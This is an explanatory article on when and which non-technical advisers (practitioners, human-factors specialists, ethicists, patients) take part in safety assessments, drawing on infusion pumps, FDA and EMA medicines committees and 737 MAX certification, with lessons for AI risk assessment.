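# Non-Technical Advisers in Safety Regulation and How to Choose Them for AI Risk

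## What a safety assessment decides and whom it consults

A safety assessment determines what harm a product could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable. Regulators ask for one before a medicine, an aircraft or a chemical plant goes into use. Engineers and scientists do most of the work, but regulators also consult non-technical advisers, whose knowledge is of something other than how the system is engineered. These advisers include nurses, airline pilots, psychologists, ethicists, members of the public and people who live near chemical plants. Governments and companies that assess artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether to consult such advisers and, if so, which ones.

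The older industries' idea of safety applies fairly directly to AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Applying that definition requires measuring the risk and judging whether it is unacceptable. Most arguments about whom to consult come back to the difference between these two tasks.

### The four steps, with an infusion pump

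An infusion pump delivers fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a set rate. Its makers follow an international standard, ISO 14971, which American companies know as *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices*, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2019). Under the standard, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and severity, judges whether the risks are acceptable, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work after release. Control is mostly redesign, and the other four steps make up the assessment.

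The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorted pump hazards by source in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. Seven of the eight groups cover problems such as kinked tubes, drained batteries, memory leaks and stuck keys, most of which an engineer can find by testing a pump on a bench. The eighth covers use. Needless alarms go off so often that a nurse stops noticing them or muffles the speaker. The software's dose limits do not suit the treatment, so the nurse bypasses them, and eventually nobody reads them. In the home, children and pets interfere with the equipment. FDA points out that these hazards "can exist even when a pump operates in accordance with its specifications", so checking the pump against its specifications will not reveal them. Trials with real users help, but they can fail to reproduce the conditions in which pumps are used. Critical-care patients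 often have more than six pumps running at once, according to *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface*, but some earlier design studies tested one pump at a time.

Estimating risk means putting a likelihood and a severity on each hazard, and the usual formula multiplies the two. Take an overdose from a mistyped rate. Its likelihood is roughly

P(harm) = P(someone enters a wrong rate) × P(the software limit does not stop it) × P(nobody notices in time)

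where each later term assumes that the earlier ones have happened. An engineer can measure how reliably the software compares an entry with its limit. How often tired people mistype, how often a ward has the limits switched on and how soon somebody looks at the pump are facts about hospitals.

Those facts can matter more than the engineering. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018), observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, checked 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts against the prescription and local policy. The error rate was 10.3% for infusions given with "smart" pumps, which have dose-limit software, and 10.8% for infusions without them. The pumps were not assigned at random, and the figures describe the technology as those hospitals had set it up in 2015 and 2016. One plausible reason for so small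 a difference is that staff don't always use the error-reduction software. In the studies collected in *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025), they used it only 45% to 80% of the time.

Judging severity also takes clinicians. More than half of the infusions that Lyons and colleagues examined departed in some way from the written order or the hospital's policy, but the clinical raters thought only 23, or 1.1% of all those examined, were potentially harmful. Flow rates alone would not show which departures were sound. Some were deliberate, as when staff adjusted a rate to what the patient needed. Others only looked sensible, as when nurses gave an antibiotic over a few minutes, the usual way, because they presumed the doctors had written three hours by mistake. The doctors had chosen three hours because the patient's kidneys were not coping.

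Even with such help, the numbers can be uncertain by a factor of ten. *Reducing number entry errors*, a paper on how people key in doses, cites an estimate that programming errors on a single model of patient-controlled painkiller pump cause 65 to 667 deaths a year in the United States.

The third step, judging whether a risk is acceptable, differs from the first two because it depends on values. Suppose a more sensitive blockage alarm catches more blocked lines but also gives more false alarms. Tests can measure how many false alarms come with each extra detection, but not how many are worth accepting. AAMI requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. It acknowledges that patients, practitioners, industry and the public may value the same risk differently, depending for instance on whether exposure seems involuntary or affects a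 vulnerable group. Habli calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one" and wants affected people, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Practice falls short of this. The published membership of the American working group that adopted the standard consists mostly of manufacturers and consultants, and includes no hospital or patient organisation.

Monitoring after release checks the earlier guesses against what happens on the wards. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, according to *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, a review of drug treatment outside hospital. Some of the faults found this way are purely matters of engineering. In April 2026 ICU Medical began correcting a pump that could start delivery without showing its dose-limit warning, a fault that FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV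 Pump* (2026) attributes to a change in software design. The next day another manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, told customers to stop using any Ivenix pump that had been dropped. A fall could loosen a cable without leaving a mark, and the touchscreen might then register touches that nobody had made. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* records two serious injuries. Engineers traced the fault to the cable, but any nurse could have told them that people on a busy ward drop pumps and may keep using one that looks intact.

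Comparing pumps across hospitals provides information that neither bench tests nor a single ward can. Herrero and colleagues describe a follow-up of more than 30,000 pumps from four manufacturers in the US Veterans Affairs hospitals, in which one manufacturer's pumps had five times as many use errors as the other three.

### Who is non-technical, and in what way

An adviser is "non-technical" if they lack technical expertise in the system under review, even if they are an expert in another field. A pharmacologist is a technical expert when a panel reviews a drug, but a non-technical adviser when it reviews the pump that delivers the drug. Collins and Evans (2002) argue more generally, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, that scientists outside their own specialism have no more special authority over a public technical decision than other citizens do.

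The term "non-technical" has narrower and broader uses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists audiences for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It puts lawyers, ethicists and social scientists under "non-technical professionals" and clinicians and pilots under "users". The broader use of "non-technical" covers both groups, because neither needs to know how the AI system is built. Four kinds of adviser are worth distinguishing because they know different things.

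Practitioners do the work in which the system is used, so they know the workarounds and the reasons for them. But they can overlook what has become habit. For example, a nurse who has silenced the same alarm for ten years may not think it worth mentioning.

Human-factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act when using equipment, and how to design for human limits. They watch people work as well as interview them, which partly corrects for the practitioner's habit. Their expertise matters most where a design relies on people responding quickly and correctly, as Boeing's 737 MAX did with its MCAS flight-control software. Buyers often don't consult them. Herrero and colleagues cite a review of Spanish public purchases of more than 12,000 infusion pumps, in which buyers included usability among their selection criteria but used neither human-factors experts nor their methods.

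Ethicists and lay members help mainly with the third step. An ethicist is trained in arguments about consent, fairness and trade-offs. A lay member sits on a committee because they do not belong to the profession under review, and can press for reasons an outsider would accept.

Affected communities are the people who would be harmed if the assessment were wrong. For the pump, they are patients and, when the pump is used at home, whoever looks after it there. Unlike an ethicist, they have a stake in the outcome, and they sometimes know things a practitioner doesn't.

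### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and Evans, two sociologists of science, distinguish two kinds of expertise that describe more exactly what an adviser can add. Contributory expertise is enough skill to contribute to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work, without being able to do it oneself. A reviewer in American Scientist treats Collins himself as the prototype of interactional expertise, because after years among gravitational-wave physicists he could discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert but could not run their experiments.

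Collins and Evans's main case is Brian Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew how sheep behaved on the fells and where the rainwater went, which bore directly on how to limit the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans say that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists, but lacked certificates. They also argue that two bodies of knowledge can be combined when only one side has interactional expertise, and that this side must take responsibility for combining them. The farmers could therefore have contributed without learning radioecology if the scientists had learned enough about sheep farming to use what they heard or, failing that, if the farmers had had a go-between whom the scientists could follow.

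So a nurse should not have to read code to help assess the pump. The nurse has contributory expertise in giving infusions, but someone on the panel must be able to translate a remark like "we always override that screen" into a claim about the software. A human-factors specialist can often do this. An ethicist also needs some interactional expertise, or they will mistake the choice of an alarm threshold for a technical detail.

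Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans give the example of long practice at lying in bed in the morning. They also reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, because anyone with specialist experience is an expert. Someone without it has the ordinary political rights of a citizen, and lay members sit on committees on that basis.

### Forms of involvement and degrees of authority

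An adviser can be a member of the regulator's staff. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists the agency's own Human Factors Premarket Evaluation Team as its contact point, so human-factors specialists can question a submission as part of routine review. A committee member comes from outside the agency, is appointed for personal expertise and contributes to the committee's collective advice. A representative member also sits on the committee but speaks for the interests of a group, such as patients or manufacturers. A witness gives evidence and leaves before the committee deliberates.

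Advisers also differ in how much power they have over the decision. At the weakest level, the authority only has to consult them. For example, anyone may comment on the pump guidance at any time, but FDA warns that it might not act on a comment until it next revises the document. At the next level, the authority may reject the advice but must explain why. At the third level, the advice is binding, and the authority or company cannot proceed without the adviser's consent. A clinical trial of an infusion pump, for instance, has to meet the rules on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that can refuse to let a study begin.

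How an adviser takes part and how much authority they have vary independently. For example, a witness may have more effect than a full committee member if the regulator must answer the witness in writing but can ignore the committee.

### The argument for inclusion, and against it

The general case for non-technical advisers has three premises:

1. How much harm a system does depends on how people use it.
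2. Engineers do not observe all of that use.
3. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, on which engineers have no special authority.

If all three hold, engineers working alone will miss some hazards, misjudge the likelihood of others, and settle a question of values by default.

For infusion pumps, the first two premises are very well supported. For AI, they hold more firmly for some risks than for others. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that many of the risks lie in a specific system and the context where it is used, rather than in the capabilities of the underlying model. This describes the risks of a hospital triage tool well. The danger that a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability) helps somebody make a bioweapon depends more on what the model can do. Nurses have less to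 add there, but a biosecurity specialist can contribute a good deal, even one who knows nothing about how the model works.

The conclusion is also weaker than its supporters sometimes claim. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written by Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, criticises the government for looking mainly to technical experts. It points to seat belts and crash-test dummies designed around the average male body, which left women less well protected, and to pulse oximeters that missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients. Both cases show that narrow expertise can lead to deaths. But the missing knowledge was about bodies, and an engineering team could have got it by measuring more of them. The examples show that such knowledge is needed, but not whether it should come from a seat on a committee, a hired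 specialist or a better study.

Opponents of wider inclusion fear that it makes assessments less technically rigorous. A panel that spends its limited hours explaining the basics has less time to check the failure analysis. Members who cannot test a claim themselves may defer to whoever sounds most confident, quite possibly the manufacturer. And if everyone with an opinion may take part in a technical decision, there is no obvious limit on who is included. Collins and Evans call this last worry the Problem of Extension. They think that scholars in their own field, after showing that people without certificates can be experts, could no longer say who is not an expert. They also warn that referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process "risks technological paralysis".

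Collins and Evans divide the decision into a technical part and a political part. People with relevant experience, certified or not, belong in the technical part, and everyone else takes part in the political part as a citizen. They later described the theory as a weapon against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. On this view, the dilution objection is strong against a lay member who votes on the failure rate of a valve. It is weak against a nurse who reports that the alarm is always off, and weaker still at the third step, where it depends on treating acceptability as a technical matter.

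The division is not clean, however. Habli holds that risk itself, not only its acceptability, is partly a social construct, because estimating it requires uncertain assumptions, such as how people will use the system. Someone has to choose those assumptions before engineers can calculate the risk. The theory also does not settle which fields of experience count. Collins and Evans are confident that sheep farming is relevant to radioactive sheep and that astrology is not, but they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to draw that line in general.

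## Clinicians and patient members on medicines committees

When the FDA is unsure about a new medicine, it can consult an advisory committee, a standing group of outsiders whose advice is not binding. Scientists, practising doctors, and patient and consumer representatives hear the same evidence and vote in public. Because the FDA publishes the transcripts, researchers can track how these advisers vote and how often the agency follows their recommendations.

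Most medicines never reach a committee. FDA staff call a committee meeting when the evidence conflicts or when they disagree among themselves or with the company, according to *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025). Diana Zuckerman heads a non-profit research centre and has taken part in hundreds of these meetings. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to an earlier count cited in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023).

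### From the question to the vote

FDA writes the questions, and their wording varies. A committee may have to say whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or vote separately on whether it is safe and whether it works. Sometimes the question is whether approval should wait for another trial. FDA often includes a question in the same list about what warnings the label should carry. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, reports the criticism that including the label question can make members think the agency expects them to vote yes.

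Preparation for an FDA advisory committee meeting takes about two months. Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) reports that the FDA notifies the company 55 days before the meeting, and the company submits its briefing paper at least 22 days before. FDA staff write their own paper, and members have two to three weeks to study both. The company's paper often runs to more than 100 pages, and the agency's is a detailed critique of the same evidence. The papers become public two days before the meeting.

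The meeting lasts about eight hours. The company presents for roughly two hours, and FDA scientists for one or two. The open public hearing takes an hour, and anyone who has signed up may speak for a few minutes. The committee spends about three hours on questions, discussion and the vote. Members used to vote in turn, which let later voters follow earlier ones. They now vote simultaneously and then explain their votes for the record.

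People who speak at the hearing are witnesses, and they are far from a random sample of patients. Leah Rand and colleagues studied 161 FDA drug advisory meetings held from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their relatives gave 48% of the testimonies, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports 82% support for approval, with higher support among people who had taken the drug or reported a conflict of interest. Companies often pay speakers' travel costs and coach them. But some witnesses have taken the drug in a trial and can describe what it was like, which gives them knowledge nobody else in the room has, as one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette for *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

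Committees seldom make much use of that knowledge. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words spoken by voting members at 49 meetings. Only 1% of those words were in exchanges with public speakers. Members questioned public speakers at ten meetings, and they questioned a patient at only two of those. The testimony can still affect votes. Several members have told Zuckerman that they backed a drug of doubtful benefit because they did not want to seem indifferent to the patients who had spoken.

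### Who sits and who votes

A typical drug committee has about a dozen medical experts, mostly clinicians. Half of the voting members at a meeting may be there for that meeting only. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 658 of the 1,315 participants in 88 meetings were temporary members, whom FDA had added for expertise relevant to the product.

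Three further seats go to people who speak for a group:

- The consumer representative speaks for the general public, and the law requires one on drug committees. Suzanne Robotti, who has held such a seat since 2017, describes the role in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *FDA Advisory Boards vote on approving new drugs* (2024) as that of a generalist who can evaluate a clinical trial without being an expert in any one disease. In Collins and Evans's terms, that is interactional expertise.
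- The patient representative has the condition under discussion or cares for someone who does. FDA has appointed them since 1991, according to Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.
- The industry representative explains the manufacturers' point of view, has no vote and cannot come from the company under review. A 1997 law created the seat, but FDA has since moved to keep company employees out of it, as BioSpace's *FDA Moves To Restrict Industry Influence on Advisory Committees* reports.

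Patient and consumer representatives normally vote on drugs, but Zuckerman's 2006 report describes them as non-voting on device panels. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* notes that some committees have no patient representative. Consumer representatives are not always lay members in the strict sense, since several in Zuckerman's sample had nursing, public health or doctoral degrees.

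### What a practising clinician adds

A drug trial typically gives an average difference between two groups of patients, with a margin of error. A statistician can judge whether chance would easily produce that difference, while a clinician who treats the disease can judge whether patients would notice it and what they would put up with to get it.

Selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, shows why the second judgement is hard. In its trial, 8.9% of patients died of adverse events that the investigators attributed to the drug. That rate would be unacceptable for a headache pill, but for people whose cancer has stopped responding to other treatments, it has to be weighed against their remaining options. FDA and its cancer committee had the same figure, but the committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of a further trial, and the agency approved the drug in 2019 without waiting. *When FDA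 and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) quotes two physicians who thought the agency's decision was a mistake.

Clinicians should also know how prescribers treat the warnings on a label. Committees often vote for approval on conditions, such as restrictions on who may take the drug, so the drug's safety depends on whether busy doctors comply. Zuckerman complains that the academic physicians on committees don't acknowledge how many prescribers learn about drugs from company representatives and never study the very long labels. A professor at a research hospital may be a poor guide to what doctors do in an ordinary practice.

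Many clinicians are weaker on the statistics. At a 1998 meeting on the arthritis drug Arava, one member admitted to being "ignorant of most statistical issues" and therefore easily impressed by data. Within a few years, reports had linked Arava to 130 severe liver reactions and 22 deaths. A member who knew more statistics might still have missed this risk, since a trial can be too small to reveal a rare harm, but a member who cannot follow the analysis has to rely on whoever presents it. Committees address this by including statisticians as well as doctors. On the device panels that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied, biostatisticians spoke an average of 373 more words than physicians, after adjustment for sex.

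Members' votes do not always match their clinical judgement. Zuckerman heard one say of a product, "I certainly would not want my mother to take it", and then vote for it.

### How patient and consumer members vote

Two members can agree on the evidence and still vote differently. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, make this precise in an economic model of FDA committees. Suppose a member thinks there is a probability p that a drug is safe and effective, and regards approving a bad drug as k times as serious as rejecting a good one. That member should vote yes when

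p / (1 − p) ≥ k

A member who considers the two mistakes equally serious (k = 1) needs p to be at least 50%. One who considers a wrong approval three times as serious needs 75%, and one who considers a wrong rejection three times as serious needs only 25%. Estimating p is a scientific question, while k is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. People with a fatal disease and no other treatment might reasonably have a low k, and a consumer representative thinking of healthier users might have a high one.

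The votes fit that pattern, though the differences are modest. The largest count, by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, a policy institute at George Mason University, covers 5,719 individual votes on 416 drugs and biological products between 1997 and 2012. Among members without a financial conflict of interest, consumer representatives voted for approval 55.9% of the time, experts 62.6% and patient representatives 68.2%. After adjustment for other characteristics, consumer representatives were 22% less likely than experts to vote yes, and patient representatives were 34% more likely. The raw percentages suggest that these are differences in odds, which look larger than differences in probability. The type of seat was the only significant predictor of how a member voted.

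Zuckerman found no such difference in an earlier, much smaller random sample of six drug committees from 1998 to 2005. Consumer representatives voted yes 75% of the time, and physicians without a research degree 73%. But the sample contained only 36 consumer votes, too few to detect a gap the size of the one the Searle researchers found. All three patient representatives in the sample voted for approval.

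The patients' votes may reflect more than their experience. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 and found that at 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies.

Each of these members has one vote among a dozen or more, so they can decide only a close result. They may have more influence through what they say, and FDA regards a member's contribution to the discussion as their main impact. None of these studies measures how often a patient's remark changed someone else's mind.

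### How often FDA follows the vote

Two studies covering partly overlapping periods compared committee votes with FDA's later decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other products from 2008 to 2015. FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those, FDA was stricter than the committee, typically declining to approve something the committee had favoured.

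Daval and colleagues looked only at medicines, over the years 2010 to 2021. Of 298 votes that they could compare with a decision, FDA's action matched 262, or 88%. When the two sides disagreed, however, the agency was usually the more lenient. The contradiction with the earlier study largely disappears once favourable and unfavourable votes on new drugs are separated and the length of follow-up is taken into account:

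| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in line with it after one year | FDA in line with it by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later committee meeting replaced.)

After a year, FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. Over time it approved more drugs from both groups, so agreement with the favourable votes rose and agreement with the unfavourable ones fell. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement at one year and therefore counted slow approvals as disagreements. Of the 48 new products that FDA had held back against a committee's advice, 29 later won approval. Many of the late approvals in Daval and colleagues' study may have rested on evidence that the committee never saw. Among drugs that FDA eventually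 approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A third of the drugs that lost a vote won approval, and the rest were still unapproved when the study ended.

The FDA rarely took new evidence back to the same committee. When it did, the advisers often changed their minds. They approved six drugs, including the diabetes treatment dapagliflozin, in a second vote after rejecting them in the first.

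Zhang and colleagues examined 27 meetings where committees voted on the safety of medicines already on sale. FDA did not follow the advice from 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, the committee had wanted a step such as a new warning, and the agency had not taken it within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three disagreements in 26 safety votes. They followed decisions for longer and left out devices, which may explain much of the difference, but patients are still exposed to the risk until a late warning is issued.

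High agreement between FDA and its advisers does not prove that the advisers influence it. Daval and colleagues mention that the advisers may persuade the agency, but they may also just predict what it was going to do anyway, or FDA may set up the committee to get the answer it wants. Agreement also doesn't show that the advice is accurate. Canen and Iaryczower tried to estimate accuracy from transcripts of meetings between 2007 and 2020, using a program that turned the presenters' answers into evidence for or against a product. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of fifteen committees and below 50% for four. They judged correctness by their model's estimate of whether the product was good, not by what later happened to patients.

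### Aducanumab

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaque from the brain, in two large trials on people with early Alzheimer's disease. It stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms. The other trial showed no benefit. Brain swelling, usually without symptoms, was common at the high dose.

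The FDA's neurology committee met in November 2020. The main question was whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given everything else that was known, including the failed trial. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 FDA approved the drug anyway, but through accelerated approval, which allows a medicine onto the market if it improves a laboratory or imaging measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was amyloid plaque, which aducanumab plainly reduced. FDA had not asked the committee whether less plaque was likely to mean slower decline. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-authored the Daval study. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes the episode as exposing FDA's struggle to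 reconcile pressure from industry and desperate patients with rigorous evaluation.

Aducanumab never sold well. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended refusing it in December 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the question of whether it worked was never answered. Two later antibodies that clear plaque, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, and both won unanimous committee votes. The advisers seem to have been right that aducanumab's own trials did not show that it worked, but FDA's reliance on plaque reduction looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021.

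### Has an overruled committee failed?

When FDA overrules an advisory committee, that does not by itself mean the committee has failed, because the law makes it an adviser and leaves the decision to FDA. If every overruled committee counted as a failure, the only successful ones would be those that agreed with FDA, and FDA could most easily do without those.

A better test is whether the disagreement helped anyone. The aducanumab vote gave insurers, hospitals and doctors a public, independent criticism of the evidence before they had to decide whether to pay for the drug or prescribe it. FDA's reputation also suffered, which gives it a reason to take the next vote seriously. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, argued in testimony to FDA that a vote makes the agency accountable and forces the committee to decide the same question the agency must decide. Robert Califf, FDA's commissioner at the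 time, wanted less emphasis on votes. Votes do lose information, and Audrey Zhang concedes about her own study that a yes or no doesn't record a member's hesitation.

This defence works only if FDA explains itself and somebody else can still act on the advice. FDA often doesn't explain itself. Committee members who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists for its *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* complained that the agency gave them no justification when it went against their vote. For most medicines, a doctor can still act on the advice when deciding whether to prescribe. When a product reaches people directly, publicity after the event protects them much less.

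Approvals against a committee's vote are also uncommon. FDA approved only six products this way from 2017 to 2022, according to a consultancy's count in the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

### Full seats in Europe

The European Medicines Agency has a separate committee for the safety of medicines, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which began work in 2012. Each EU country appoints a member. The European Commission adds six scientific experts, one member to represent health professionals and one to represent patients' organisations. These two representatives have the same vote as the other members and serve renewable three-year terms. EU law gave patients no such seat on the committee that recommends new medicines for approval.

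PRAC's review of valproate shows what such members can contribute. Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder but can seriously harm a child exposed to it in the womb. PRAC strengthened the warnings in 2014, but by 2017 there were signs that they still weren't reaching many women. The committee held the agency's first public hearing, where patients and families described what doctors had and had not told them. In 2018 it recommended much tighter restrictions, including a pregnancy prevention programme and a visual warning on the box. The toxicology had been known for years, but patients and practitioners were well placed to tell the committee that the warnings weren't working.

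The American and European seats suit different kinds of knowledge. Kanter and Mankowitz's figures imply that an FDA patient representative attended only two or three meetings in ten years, and a consumer representative about six. A patient who comes for one meeting knows the disease but has to learn the procedure on the day. A PRAC member sits through discussions of hundreds of medicines and has time to acquire interactional expertise, but will have personal experience of very few of the diseases. PRAC normally deliberates in private and publishes minutes afterwards, so fewer people hear a patient member lose an argument there than at FDA.

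### The charge of redundancy and delay

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop holding committee meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a tremendous amount of work for companies and the agency. He thought their main use was to let the public see how FDA worked, and FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters. The agency had held seven committee meetings since January, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. It partly replaced the committees with panels the commissioner picked himself, but returned to committees in 2026.

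FDA staff often call a committee because they disagree among themselves, the Yale researcher Reshma Ramachandran told KFF Health News. In those cases the agency has no settled view for the advice to duplicate, so the 88% agreement rate, which seems to support Tidmarsh, doesn't necessarily mean the advice was unneeded. Peter Lurie, who heads CSPI, answered the point about letters by saying that a rejection letter explains a decision already made, whereas at a meeting FDA gets advice while it can still affect the decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, added that outside experts may ask questions that neither FDA nor the company had thought of.

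The complaint about work has more substance. The committees that review medical products cost $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, not counting what companies spend on preparing. Shorter meetings may not be worth the saving, however. When Canen and Iaryczower simulated halving or abolishing the discussion, the recommendations generally became much less accurate. Members learnt significantly more by asking questions than they could have from the papers alone.

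Tidmarsh also proposed that committees take up general questions, such as which outcomes a trial of a muscular dystrophy drug should measure. Clinicians and patients can help a good deal with these questions because they can say what counts as a benefit before a company spends years measuring something else. A committee on Alzheimer's trials could have advised FDA on amyloid plaque well before 2021, but it could not have told the agency how to interpret two aducanumab trials that contradicted each other.

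## Human-factors specialists and pilots in aircraft certification

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the design meets its safety rules. Part of that case is a prediction of how pilots will respond when a system fails. The manufacturer may count on them to notice and correct the failure, and a failure they can easily correct needs less backup equipment. A medicines committee can see how patients fared in a trial, but for the 737 MAX, Boeing and the FAA never checked their assumptions about how pilots would react to a failure under realistic conditions. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

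### Test pilots, airline pilots and human-factors scientists

Test pilots know how an aircraft behaves at its limits. Those who work on new designs have usually been to a test pilot school, where they flew several types of aircraft and learned to judge handling and cockpit design, according to *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), a guide from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). But in a certification test, they typically know which failure is coming and how to respond.

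Airline pilots know how crews use an aircraft day to day, with their own company's training, checklists and routes, and they don't expect anything to break on an ordinary flight. Test pilots and airline pilots both have contributory expertise, but in different work. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says that test pilots may not fully understand operations, the pilots who evaluate operations may not fully understand certification, and the two groups may communicate too little.

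A human-factors scientist may not be able to fly, but can design a test that shows how performance varies between people and conditions. Such a test can measure how long many pilots take to recognise a failure that none of them has seen before, which no pilot could say from experience. If nobody has measured this, the scientist can at least point that out.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Three federal rules bear most directly on the crew:

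- **14 CFR 25.1302** covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified, trained pilots can safely do every task the equipment is meant for, with each item on its own and in combination with the others.
- **14 CFR 25.1309** covers failures. The manufacturer normally writes a safety assessment of what can go wrong, singly and in combination, and shows that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it is.
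- **14 CFR 25.1322** covers alerts. An alert must help the crew to identify the problem and decide what, if anything, to do. They must be able to notice and understand it in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts go off together.

Under 25.1309, manufacturers class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The customary limits are about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure per ten million and one catastrophic failure per billion. The class depends partly on how the pilots respond. A failure that only adds to their workload if they correct it within seconds may destroy the aircraft if they don't. A manufacturer that makes optimistic assumptions about pilots therefore puts the failure in a lower class, which permits a simpler design.

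The rules also have little effect on a system that the manufacturer leaves out of their scope. The FAA approved the MAX as an amended version of a 1967 design, a process that focuses on changes to the design. Boeing did not identify MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both crashes, as subject to 25.1302, so nobody assessed it under that rule or designed human-factors tests for it.

Boeing also obtained exceptions from parts of the alerting rule, arguing that new kinds of alert might confuse pilots who moved to the MAX from the previous 737. This assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

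### MCAS and the four-second pilot

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high "angle of attack"). The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software to counter this. If a sensor showed too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

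Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) attributes this classification to assumptions about the crew. Boeing expected pilots to readily recognise that the stabiliser was moving, immediately bring the aircraft back into trim, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

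"At once" meant about four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react, and manufacturers had come to use those figures as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so by the time the pilot responded it would have moved

4 s × 0.27°/s ≈ 1.1°

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. On both accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds, which at that rate comes to about two and a half degrees. Boeing also reasoned that several activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would correct the trim after each.

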